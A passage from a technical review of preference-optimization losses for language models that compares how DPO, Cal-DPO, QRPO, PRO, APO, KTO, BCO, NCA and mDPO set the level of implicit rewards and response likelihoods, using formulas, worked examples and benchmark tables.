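The optimal log-ratios are 5 − 4.31 = +0.69 for the good responses and −5 − 4.31 = −9.31 for the bad ones. The optimal policy moves almost all its probability to the good half, which nearly doubles the probability of each good response and gives a log-ratio of about log 2 ≈ 0.69. With a log-ratio of +5, the good responses would have a total probability of about 74, but total probability cannot exceed 1.

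The two sets of targets have the same margin of 10 between the log-ratios, so the DPO loss would be the same for both. They differ only in level, and the difference depends on how often the reference model already writes good responses:

| Reference probability on good responses | log Z | Optimal log-ratio, good responses | Optimal log-ratio, bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.89 | +0.11 | −9.89 |
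| 50% | 4.31 | +0.69 | −9.31 |
| 10% | 2.70 | +2.30 | −7.70 |
| 1% | 0.40 | +4.60 | −5.40 |
| 0.67% | 0 | +5 | −5 |

Cal-DPO's targets are correct for a model that writes a good response about once in 150 attempts. A model that already does well on a prompt can only slightly raise the probability of its good responses, so most of the margin has to come from lowering the probability of the bad ones.

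### When a target of +5 is within reach

These limits apply to averages over responses sampled from the reference model. The limit for a single response is much looser, since its log-ratio can rise as far as $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where its probability is one. For example, a 400-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.5 starts at a log-probability of −277. Raising it by 5, to −272, takes almost no probability from other responses. A model could do the same for thousands of such responses to one prompt.

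This is a good defense of Cal-DPO on the data Xiao and colleagues used. Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, and most of them are probably very unlikely under the model in training, so each can individually reach +5. Even with on-policy data, a model could memorize the chosen responses in its training set and make them all more likely, while fresh samples from the reference model became less likely on average. Log-ratios on held-out samples are therefore a better test of the ceiling than log-ratios on training pairs.

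The defense weakens as β gets smaller. At β = 0.001, which Xiao and colleagues also used, the target is +500, but the 400-token response above can gain only 277. Responses also share the model's parameters, so an update that raises the probability of one chosen response raises that of similar responses too. If the model already writes many responses of that kind, their total probability soon approaches its limit.

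### Quantile rewards and a known partition function

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, by Simon Matrenok, Skander Moalla and Caglar Gulcehre, keeps $\log Z$ in the target and makes it computable. The method, QRPO, uses the fact that $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses from the reference model. This average depends only on how the responses' rewards are distributed, so computing it doesn't require listing the responses.

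Sampling is still a poor way to estimate this average, because rare responses with very high rewards dominate it. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples. According to the QRPO paper, the earlier method DRO learns the partition function jointly with the policy, which makes training more complicated and less stable.

QRPO avoids the estimate by replacing each reward with its quantile among the reference model's responses, $R_q$. As long as ties are rare, the quantiles of those responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is a simple integral:

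$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

The loss for one response is the squared difference between its implicit reward and its target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}} = \left(R_q(x, y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Training starts with a log-ratio of zero, so the likelihood of a response should rise only if its quantile exceeds $\beta \log Z$. At β = 0.1, $Z$ is about 2,203 and the threshold is 0.77. Only responses above roughly the 77th percentile of the reference model's own output should become more likely, and the other 77% should become less likely. A smaller β raises the threshold:

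| β | Threshold percentile | Target log-ratio, best response | Target log-ratio, worst response | Cal-DPO target, any chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77 | +2.3 | −7.7 | +5 |
| 0.01 | 95 | +4.6 | −95 | +50 |
| 0.001 | 99.3 | +6.9 | −993 | +500 |

QRPO's target makes the best possible response about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. Dividing β by ten therefore adds only 2.3 to that response's log-ratio target, whereas Cal-DPO's target grows tenfold. At β = 0.1, the average QRPO target is −2.7, which is below the ceiling of zero.

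A better-than-average response can become less likely under QRPO because the optimal policy resembles sampling $1/\beta + 1$ responses and keeping the best. At β = 0.1 that means keeping the best of 11, and a response at the 60th percentile is rarely better than all ten others. An exact best-of-11 policy makes a response more likely only above the 79th percentile, which is close to QRPO's threshold at the 77th.

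QRPO has to estimate the quantiles from samples, and the experiments used between 1 and 20 responses from the reference model for each prompt. With one response, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as that response and 0 otherwise, so at β = 0.1 the target is either +2.3 or −7.7. The percentile rule then holds only as an average over many similar examples. One response was enough when a stronger model had written the training responses. When the training responses were sampled from the starting model, results improved steadily with more reference responses.

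### What happened to the likelihoods under QRPO

The thresholds predicted well whether log-ratios would rise or fall during training. In one preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, this puts the chosen responses above the threshold, with a target log-ratio of about +1.4, and the rejected ones below it, with a target of about −3.2. After a brief initial dip, the chosen log-ratios rose above zero while the rejected ones fell. At values of β from 0.0001 to 0.01, where 0.91 is below the threshold, both the chosen and rejected log-ratios fell.

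When the starting model generated the training responses, their average likelihood fell at every β from 0.0001 to 0.1. The ceiling on the average log-ratio also predicts this drop, and would predict it for any training method that changed the policy substantially. A falling average on such data therefore doesn't indicate a faulty loss.

QRPO's best chat results came at β = 0.0003. At that β, the threshold is about the 99.8th percentile, so nearly every training response has a target below zero. Restoring the partition function at small β makes likelihood displacement part of the target rather than preventing it.

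The researchers found that these runs improved quickly at first and later got sharply worse. They suspect this happened because the loss lowered the probability of many responses without controlling where that probability went. For models that handle many kinds of task, they recommend a larger β and several rounds of training, with fresh samples and a new reference model in each round.

They support this advice with a short proof that $N$ rounds at β lead to the same optimal policy as one round at $\beta/N$. The proof assumes a fixed reward, but updating the reference model changes every quantile. Repeated rounds with new quantiles therefore move the policy further than the formula suggests. For example, two rounds at β = 0.1 would make the best response about 100 times as likely, compared with 20 times for one round at 0.05.

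### Chat and coding results for QRPO

The main comparison covers DPO, SimPO and REBEL. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. REBEL fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two reward scores, so it uses numerical rewards but doesn't constrain the absolute level of the implicit rewards. The researchers trained 225 models with each method and chose among them using a validation set.

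The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to chat prompts. The last column gives the average percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems. The responses in Magpie-Air come from a model stronger than either starting model.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
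|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO leads clearly with Llama on UltraFeedback. With Mistral on UltraFeedback it ties with DPO and SimPO, and elsewhere its lead over the next-best method is small. Its 2.5-point lead over DPO on LeetCode is small relative to the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points.

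The comparison with REBEL is the most informative about levels, because both methods fit log-ratios to numerical rewards but only QRPO sets a target value for each log-ratio. QRPO beats REBEL in all five columns, by 3.7 to 10.3 points. But QRPO also replaces the raw scores with quantiles, which changes how far apart the targets are, so the effect of the level can't be separated from the effect of this rescaling using the table alone.

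*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* also reports that QRPO and REBEL favor long answers less than DPO and SimPO do, based on Llama trained on Magpie-Air. With Llama on UltraFeedback, QRPO's win rate fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after the length correction, so the judge may have rewarded it for long answers there.

### Splitting the DPO loss in two

QRPO needs numerical rewards and samples from the reference model. Guo and colleagues start from ordinary preference labels and look for the point at which DPO stops constraining the absolute level of implicit rewards. Their method is Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO).

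The idea is easiest to see for one pair. Write $m$ for the margin, $\hat r_w - \hat r_l$. Since $\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m) = m$, the DPO loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log \sigma(m) = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2} m}_{\text{optimizer}} + \underbrace{\left[-\tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-m)\right]}_{\text{regularizer}}$$

The optimizer part pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected reward down, always with a strength of 1/2. The regularizer is smallest at a margin of zero and pulls the two rewards together, with a strength of 0.23 at a margin of 1 and 0.493 at a margin of 5. The DPO gradient shrinks at wide margins because this pull almost cancels the optimizer's push.

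Guo and colleagues prove a version of this for the average over all responses that could appear in the data. In this average, the optimizer weights each response by its chance of beating another random response, minus 1/2. The regularizer compares the policy's predicted preference for every pair of responses with a probability of 1/2, and it contains no labels.

If the regularizer covers every possible response, it reaches its minimum only when all log-ratios are equal, which makes the policy identical to the reference model. Standard DPO computes the regularizer only on labeled pairs, which leaves the absolute reward level unconstrained. On a single pair, for example, the regularizer is also at its minimum when both log-ratios are −40. Since the regularizer needs no labels, Guo and colleagues propose computing it over all possible responses and using the labeled responses only for the optimizer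 term.

The paper's Corollary 3.3 describes the best policy under this loss, if one exists. All unseen or tied responses have the same ratio $C$ of new to old probability. The ratio is above $C$ for responses that won more often than they lost, and below $C$ for those that lost more often.

$C$ need not be 1. If a rejected response had a probability of one half under the reference model and fell to zero, while the chosen response stayed rare, $C$ would be close to 2. When a prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, however, the chosen response has the highest ratio, which must be above 1 for the probabilities to sum to one. The full loss therefore always raises the chosen response above its reference likelihood.

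QRPO can give the opposite result for the same pair because its samples show how good the reference model's other responses are. PRO lacks this information and treats all unseen responses as neutral.

### The hyper response

Nobody can compute the full regularizer for a language model, so PRO pools all the unseen responses into one item, which Guo and colleagues call a hyper response, $\mathcal{H}$. Its probability is one minus the probabilities of the labeled responses, and its implicit reward follows from that:

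$$\hat r(x, \mathcal{H}) = \beta \log \frac{1 - \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

For pairwise data, the loss becomes the DPO loss plus two more comparisons, one in which the chosen response ties with $\mathcal{H}$ and one in which the rejected response does. Guo and colleagues prove that pooling the unseen responses leaves the optimal probabilities of the labeled responses unchanged. However, the loss no longer controls how the total probability of the unseen responses is divided among them.

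For responses of ordinary length, $\mathcal{H}$ has a probability so close to one, before and after training, that its implicit reward is practically zero. In all the reported experiments, Guo and colleagues simply set it to zero. The two ties then amount to a penalty on each labeled response for moving away from its reference likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) + \log\cosh\frac{\hat r_w}{2} + \log\cosh\frac{\hat r_l}{2} + \text{constant}$$

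On pairwise data, PRO's loss in its tested form is lowest when the implicit rewards are about +0.76 and −0.76, for any pair and any β. Cal-DPO's targets are +0.5 and −0.5. Both methods steer the rewards toward fixed values on either side of zero, though they come from quite different arguments.

They differ in how hard they pull. For the three policies that have the same DPO loss at β = 0.1, the added penalties are:

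| Log-ratios (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | Penalty in PRO | Penalty in Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −8 | 0.313 | 0.08 | 18 |
| −10, −20 | 0.313 | 0.55 | 450 |
| −40, −50 | 0.313 | 3.14 | 4,050 |

The gradient of PRO's penalty with respect to an implicit reward never exceeds 1/2 in magnitude, so it remains comparable in size to that of the DPO term. In the last two rows, PRO pushes up both the chosen and rejected responses, as Cal-DPO does.

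The sum-to-one rule has so little effect on a single pair of rare responses that Guo and colleagues could leave it out of the computation. In their experiments, the assumption that a labeled response should tie with everything else fixes the reward level. At β = 0.003, one of the settings they used, the loss is lowest at log-ratios of about ±250, but a 300-token response with a typical token probability of 0.5 cannot gain that much log-probability.

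### Results for PRO

Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH with β = 0.1. Under DPO, responses became much longer as training went on and the win rate fell, while length and win rate both stayed steady under PRO. They also report that PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses.

KTO, which learns from single responses marked as desired or undesired, did worse. Its average response length grew from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate fell by 6.64%. KTO scores each response against a reference value, so its loss depends on the absolute reward level, unlike DPO's. Guo and colleagues suspect that KTO's loss flattens when a desired response has lost a lot of probability, making the gradient too weak to restore it.

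They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. PRO-P is the version for pairs, and PRO-B is for single responses with binary labels. NCA is another method that scores responses individually.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | ARC | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.69 | 4.87 | 51.54 | 2.40 | 42.23 | 29.02 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 5.52 | 61.77 | 19.22 | 43.45 | 32.04 |
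| KTO | 17.39 | 5.98 | 55.38 | 25.69 | 41.00 | 33.04 |
| NCA | 17.21 | 6.03 | 58.62 | 26.43 | 42.35 | 32.14 |
| PRO-P | 20.21 | 6.06 | 61.26 | 29.02 | 43.81 | 32.59 |
| PRO-B | 20.46 | 6.06 | 59.81 | 30.13 | 42.72 | 32.81 |

The clearest difference is on IFEval, where all four alternatives beat DPO by at least 6 points and PRO-P beats it by almost 10. Cal-DPO's largest gain was also on IFEval, and in both cases the SFT model had scored close to zero. DPO scores best on ARC. Each entry is the best result over several values of β, without error bars, so differences of a point or less mean little.

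PRO also accepts numerical scores. Increasing the scored responses per prompt from two to four raised its TruthfulQA score from 45.90 to 49.45 but left its ARC score unchanged at 59.47.

In the hardest test, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desired responses in Anthropic-HH, leaving about 100 undesired responses for every desired one. Nearly every example then lowers the likelihood of some response, and the model depends on the regularizer to keep the overall level from collapsing.

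With the settings that had worked best on the full data, PRO-B won only 5.57% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, and KTO won 22.56%. Both models produced a lot of repeated and meaningless text. Multiplying β by 10 or 100 did not fix this. Guo and colleagues explain that β changes how quickly the regularizer's pull reaches its maximum, while a second coefficient, α, sets that maximum. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 brought PRO-B's win rate to 57.21%.

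This is higher than the 53.37% that PRO-B reached with the full dataset, but that run used α = 2.5 and might also have improved with a larger α. When Guo and colleagues instead discarded 99% of the undesired responses, PRO-B won 48.87% and KTO 48.33% with the same settings as before. Raising α to 10 brought PRO-B to 50.64%, a much smaller gain than in the first test.

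## Choosing the direction with anchored preference optimization

Cal-DPO and PRO push the likelihood of the chosen response above its reference likelihood, however good or bad the responses in the pair are. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues object that both responses may be worse than what the model already writes. By their estimate, models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate those responses could harm it, though the same training could improve a weaker model.

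D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed a family of losses called anchored preference optimization (APO), first released in August 2024 and published in final form in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025. The family includes any loss that compares the two responses and also constrains at least one of their rewards, so Cal-DPO fits the definition. They concentrate on two members that move the chosen response's reward in opposite directions. They recommend APO-zero if the chosen responses are better than the model's own, and APO-down if they are worse.

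### The two losses and their gradients

Both losses use the logistic function σ directly, where DPO uses its logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

APO-zero scores each response separately and has no margin term. APO-down has a margin term that works much like DPO and a second term that pushes down the chosen response's reward.

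The slope of the logistic function is $\delta(x) = \sigma(x)\,(1 - \sigma(x))$. It peaks at 0.25 when $x$ is zero and falls off equally on both sides, to 0.197 at ±1, 0.105 at ±2 and 0.018 at ±4. Gradient descent moves each reward against the gradient of the loss, which gives these pushes (positive means up):

| Loss | Push on the chosen reward | Push on the rejected reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ | $-\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ |
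| APO-zero | $\delta(\hat r_w)$ | $-\delta(\hat r_l)$ |
| APO-down | $\delta(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) - \delta(\hat r_w)$ | $-\delta(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$ |

DPO always pushes the chosen reward up and the rejected reward down with equal force, so the loss puts no net force on their level. Under APO-down, the margin terms cancel and leave $-\delta(\hat r_w)$, which is a net downward force for any pair of rewards. Under APO-zero, the net force is upward whenever the chosen reward is closer to zero than the rejected one.

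Both APO losses have a lower bound of −1, which neither reaches at finite rewards. APO-zero approaches it as the chosen reward grows without limit and the rejected reward falls without limit. APO-down approaches it as both rewards fall without limit and the margin keeps growing. Training therefore pushes the rewards away from zero, so zero is an anchor in a different sense from Cal-DPO's targets.

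### If the two rewards could move independently

If each reward responded only to its own term in the APO-zero loss, the chosen reward would rise from zero at the same rate as the rejected reward fell, and both would slow as they moved further from zero.

The slowdown also affects a chosen response that has already lost most of its likelihood, so APO-zero can prevent a collapse in the chosen likelihood but can do little to reverse one. At a reward of −4, the upward push is only 0.018, the same as at +4. With a fixed step size, the number of steps needed to return to zero from a reward of $-x$ is proportional to $x + \sinh x$. A response at −4 therefore needs about 14 times as many steps as one at −1, and a response at −8 needs nearly 700 times as many.

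Anchored preference optimization (APO) pushes on the chosen response much harder than DPO does when the margin is wide but the chosen response is still near its reference likelihood. For example, if the rejected reward has fallen to −4 while the chosen reward is still zero, DPO pushes the chosen response up with a weight of only 0.018. APO-zero pushes it up with its maximum weight of 0.25, and APO-down pushes it down with a weight of 0.232.

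At the start of training, both rewards are zero, and APO-down's two terms push the chosen reward by +0.25 and −0.25. These pushes cancel, so the loss directly affects only the rejected response. As the rejected reward drops and the margin grows, the upward push weakens and the chosen reward starts to fall too.

The push on the chosen reward is also zero where the margin equals $-\hat r_w$, which means $\hat r_l = 2 \hat r_w$. The loss pushes the chosen reward down when it is above $\hat r_l / 2$ and back up when it is below. If both rewards follow their pushes with the same step size, the chosen reward is about −0.08 when the rejected one reaches −1, −0.5 at −2, and −1.7 at −4. After that, the chosen reward falls about half as fast as the rejected one and stays slightly above $\hat r_l / 2$.

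The three policies that DPO cannot tell apart show how the two losses respond to the level. DPO's push is 0.269 in every case.

| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | APO-zero, chosen | APO-zero, rejected | APO-down, chosen | APO-down, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2, −0.8 | +0.248 | −0.214 | −0.051 | −0.197 |
| −1, −2 | +0.197 | −0.105 | 0 | −0.197 |
| −4, −5 | +0.018 | −0.007 | +0.179 | −0.197 |

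In the last row, APO-down raises the chosen reward ten times as strongly as APO-zero does, even though APO-down is meant to lower it. Its margin term still pushes the two responses apart, but the term that lowers the chosen reward now has almost no effect.

Squared-error targets do the opposite. From the first row to the last, Cal-DPO's pull on the chosen response grows fifteenfold, whereas APO-zero's shrinks by a factor of 14. A squared error will eventually bring back a response whose probability has collapsed, but it also lets a few extreme pairs dominate the update. If a rater picked the wrong response, for example, its probability may barely rise during training, and a squared error will keep pulling on that pair harder than on any other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite KTO's developers, who hold that a fading weight makes training more robust.

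### Shared parameters and held-out rewards

In a real model, the chosen and rejected responses share parameters, which limits APO-zero's initial control over their likelihoods. When the policy and the reference model are identical, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the chosen and rejected rewards are −0.25 and 0.25 for APO-zero, and −0.5 and 0.5 for DPO. The two parameter gradients therefore have the same direction and differ only in length, so if DPO's first update lowers the chosen likelihood, APO-zero's does too.

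APO-zero behaves differently from DPO once the rejected reward has fallen. Suppose that pushing down the rejected response lowers the chosen reward 1.2 times as much as an equal push on the chosen response raises it. DPO always applies equal pushes, so the chosen reward falls at every step as long as that ratio holds. Under APO-zero it also falls at first. But when the chosen reward is −0.5 and the rejected reward is −3, APO-zero pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.235 and the rejected one down with a weight of only 0.045. The upward push now has the larger effect, so the chosen reward begins to recover.

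D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four preference datasets with β = 0.1 and tracked the rewards of chosen and rejected responses on 100 held-out pairs from each. On every dataset, APO-zero produced the highest rewards for both kinds of response, and APO-down produced the lowest. DPO's rewards started close to APO-zero's, then dropped and followed APO-down's for the rest of training.

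DPO resembles APO-zero early in training because their first updates go in the same direction. The loss alone doesn't explain why DPO's rewards later drop, since it puts no net force on their absolute level. The drop must come from how the chosen and rejected responses interact through the shared parameters. This interaction may also explain why rejected rewards were highest under APO-zero, even though APO-zero pushes them down directly. That push weakens as the rewards fall, while anything that raises the rewards of chosen responses can also raise those of similar rejected ones.

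These results support the claim that a developer can choose the reward level by choosing the loss. But they only show how the three methods rank, and the highest of the three chosen rewards can still be negative. In benchmark tests, DPO's scores correlated more closely with APO-down's than with APO-zero's, as DPO's rewards later in training would suggest.

### Anchors that move during training

APO-zero keeps its anchor at zero throughout training. KTO compares each reward with a reference point that depends on how far the policy has drifted. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write a version for pairs:

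$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big) - \sigma\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \hat r_l\big)$$

Before training, the KL divergence is zero and the gradient is identical to APO-zero's. If the divergence later reaches 20, the anchor at β = 0.1 is +2, and the gradient raises a chosen response's reward most strongly when that reward is +2. A rejected response with a reward of +1 is already below the anchor, even though it is more likely than it was under the reference model.

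Computing the divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response. KTO implementations estimate it from mismatched outputs within a training batch, according to *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a later method. The original paper, *KTO* (2024), holds the reference point fixed during each update, so the model cannot lower the loss by moving it.

As the anchor rises, chosen responses with low rewards fall further below it and get a weaker push. With the anchor at +2, a chosen response at −2 is 4 below it and gets a push of only 0.018. Guo and colleagues suspected this kind of weakening when KTO did badly in their experiments.

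The fading push also has no stopping point when raters disagree. If a share $p$ of the labels favor a response and the rest count against it, *KTO* shows that the net push is proportional to $(2p - 1)\,\delta$, provided both kinds of label have equal weight. With 60% in favor, the push is a fifth as strong as it would be if all the labels were favorable, but it still raises the reward, however high the reward already is. APO-zero has the same property. For the same split, the DPO loss is minimized at a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

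KTO's developers reported that KTO works well without supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, while DPO benefits from it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this difference to the anchor, because KTO already raises the likelihood of the chosen responses and DPO may not. They add that raising this likelihood could harm a strong model if the chosen responses are worse than its own.

An anchor can also move down. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that should say yes to chosen responses and no to rejected ones. Their method, BCO, was designed for data in which users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to single responses. For a pair, with an anchor $s$, the classification loss is

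$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - s) - \log \sigma(s - \hat r_l)$$

This loss is always larger than the DPO loss. To see why, set $s$ to zero and multiply out the terms inside the logarithms:

$$(1 + e^{-\hat r_w})(1 + e^{\hat r_l}) = 1 + e^{-(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)} + e^{-\hat r_w} + e^{\hat r_l}$$

The logarithm of the left side is the classification loss, and the logarithm of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The last two terms are the excess, which depends on the level of the rewards. For rewards of −4 and −5, the excess is 54.6 when $s = 0$. Jung and colleagues prove that the excess is smallest when $s$ is midway between the two rewards. In this example, moving $s$ to −4.5 reduces it to 1.2.

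Setting the anchor $s$ to the midpoint of the two rewards removes the constraint on their level. Each reward is then half a margin away from the anchor, so the loss becomes $-2 \log \sigma\big((\hat r_w - \hat r_l)/2\big)$, which depends only on the margin. In practice, BCO uses a single anchor for the whole dataset, a moving average of the midpoint between the mean rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. This still discourages one prompt's rewards from drifting away from the rest. But if every reward falls by 4, the anchor soon falls by 4 too, and the loss returns to its previous value.

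Jung and colleagues tested the moving anchor on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, using StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. With the anchor at zero, the classification loss did worse than DPO. Moving the anchor improved the win rate on both datasets with both models. The method then beat DPO with StableLM on Anthropic-HH and with Mistral on UltraFeedback. On Anthropic-HH, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's gain.

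They attribute the improvement to a tighter bound on the DPO loss. It could equally come from no longer requiring the chosen rewards to be positive, because the same change does both. The reference models in these experiments had usually been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, so an anchor at zero required raising the likelihood of those responses further.

### Noise contrastive alignment and its target of log 2

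APO-zero pulls weakly on collapsed responses because it uses σ rather than log σ. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) proposed NCA, an anchored loss that uses log σ and also has a finite target for the chosen response.

They start from a guessing game. Someone draws a response either from the optimal policy or from the reference model, with equal chances, and the task is to guess which. The probability that it came from the optimal policy is $\pi^*/(\pi^* + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which equals σ applied to the optimal policy's log-ratio. Training a model to play this game well teaches it the value of each log-ratio, including the level. For a preference pair, the loss is

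$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2} \log \sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

The first term pushes the chosen reward up with a force of $1 - \sigma(\hat r_w)$. The second pushes it down with a force of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(\hat r_w)$. They balance when

$$1 - \sigma(\hat r_w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\hat r_w), \qquad \sigma(\hat r_w) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \hat r_w = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

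Only the third term affects the rejected reward. It pushes this reward down at every value, so the reward has no finite target, but the push weakens as the reward falls.

A log-ratio of log 2 means that the policy has doubled a response's probability. This would happen if the reference model could write only these two responses, each with a probability of one half, and the policy always wrote the better one. But the reward is β times the log-ratio, so a reward of log 2 means a doubling only when β is 1. At β = 0.1, it means a log-ratio of 6.9, which makes the chosen response 1,024 times as likely as under the reference model.

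NCA also accepts numerical scores $r$ for several responses to the same prompt. Each response $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, its share of the sum of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over all $K$ responses, where α controls how sharply the weights favor the best response. The upward term is now weighted by $w_i$ and the downward term by $1/K$, so the target reward is $\log(K w_i)$. With scores of 9, 7, 6 and 4 and α = 1, the targets are +1.2, −0.8, −1.8 and −3.8. The loss lowers the reward of the second-best response even though it scored 7. The target for the best response is never below zero, however poor that response is, so the objection of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also applies to NCA.

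Chen and colleagues found that the likelihood of preferred responses rose under NCA and fell under DPO. They then trained two models from the company Mistral on UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, and tested them on eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and mathematics:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, average score | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
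| Mixtral-8×7B, average score | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

About three-quarters of NCA's lead over DPO with the smaller model comes from two sets of elementary word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, NCA reduced that model's score from 28.1 to 26.8, while DPO raised it to 31.7. With the larger model, NCA beat DPO on seven benchmarks and tied with it on the eighth.

The absolute targets brought no clear benefit on chat. Chen and colleagues compared NCA with InfoNCA, a generalization of DPO that uses the same numerical scores as NCA but compares responses only with each other. InfoNCA scored slightly higher on MT-Bench (7.63 against 7.52) and AlpacaEval (92.35 against 90.31), but human judges slightly preferred NCA. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where the preferred response is often a correct answer worth copying, and suggest DPO may suit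 tasks such as summarization and role-play.

### A separate anchor for the chosen response

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and add an anchor term to it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *mDPO* for models that answer questions about images. They called the term anchored preference optimization, two months before APO was released. The term is $-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - a)$, where the anchor $a$ is zero by default. They note that a developer can choose another value to suit the data, or anchor the rejected reward in the opposite direction.

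The table compares the push that this term exerts on the chosen reward with the pushes of APO-zero and NCA.

| Chosen reward | −4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero | +0.02 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Anchor term in mDPO | +0.98 | +0.73 | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| NCA | +0.97 | +0.60 | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.47 |

APO-zero and NCA push the chosen response's reward up equally hard at the start of training, but at a reward of −4 NCA's push is about 55 times as strong. The anchor term in mDPO is about as strong as NCA's push at that point, and it never pushes the reward back down. The pushes from NCA and mDPO stay below 1 however far the reward falls, so an extreme pair can't dominate training as it could with a squared error.

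Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to address the problem that DPO can teach a model to ignore the image. A model trained on preference pairs without the images scored about as well as one trained with the images. They therefore added another loss term, which compares the same response given the original image and given a randomly cropped version that lacks useful detail.

With both additions, the 3-billion-parameter model Bunny scored 2.96 out of 6 on MMHalBench, a test of whether answers about images are accurate, compared with 2.28 under DPO. Its rate of answers with invented content was 42%, compared with 56% under DPO. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA improved from 2.14 to 2.39. These gains reflect the image term as well as the anchor. But on another benchmark, Bunny's answers mentioned 67.4% of the objects in the picture, compared with 74.1% under DPO.

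*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) tests APO-zero's fading push more directly. It replaces σ with a hinge, which pushes with constant force until a reward passes a set threshold and then stops. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, most rewards never reached the threshold, so in practice the push stayed constant throughout training.

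A push that doesn't fade brought no reliable gain at this scale. The hinge version won 36.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 34.0% for ordinary APO-zero, or 17.1% against 15.7% after correcting for answer length. Yao and colleagues report standard deviations of about 1.7 points, so these differences could be noise. A smoothed version of the hinge, which also keeps pulling on low rewards, won 12.7% after the length correction, below the 16.4% of the model before preference training.

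### Likelihoods in a speech model

The clearest measurements of whether these anchors move likelihoods in the intended direction come from speech synthesis. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained CosyVoice, which generates speech as a sequence of tokens, on preference pairs. The chosen response was always a human recording, and the rejected response was the model's own speech. They compared DPO, APO-zero and NCA with WPO, a DPO variant that gives more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to produce. The table shows how much each method changed the average log-probability per token on a fixed set of human recordings and samples from the original model.

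| Objective | β | Human recordings | Original model's speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| WPO | 0.1 | −0.295 | −1.191 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | +0.083 | −0.516 |
| NCA | 0.1 | +0.033 | −0.420 |
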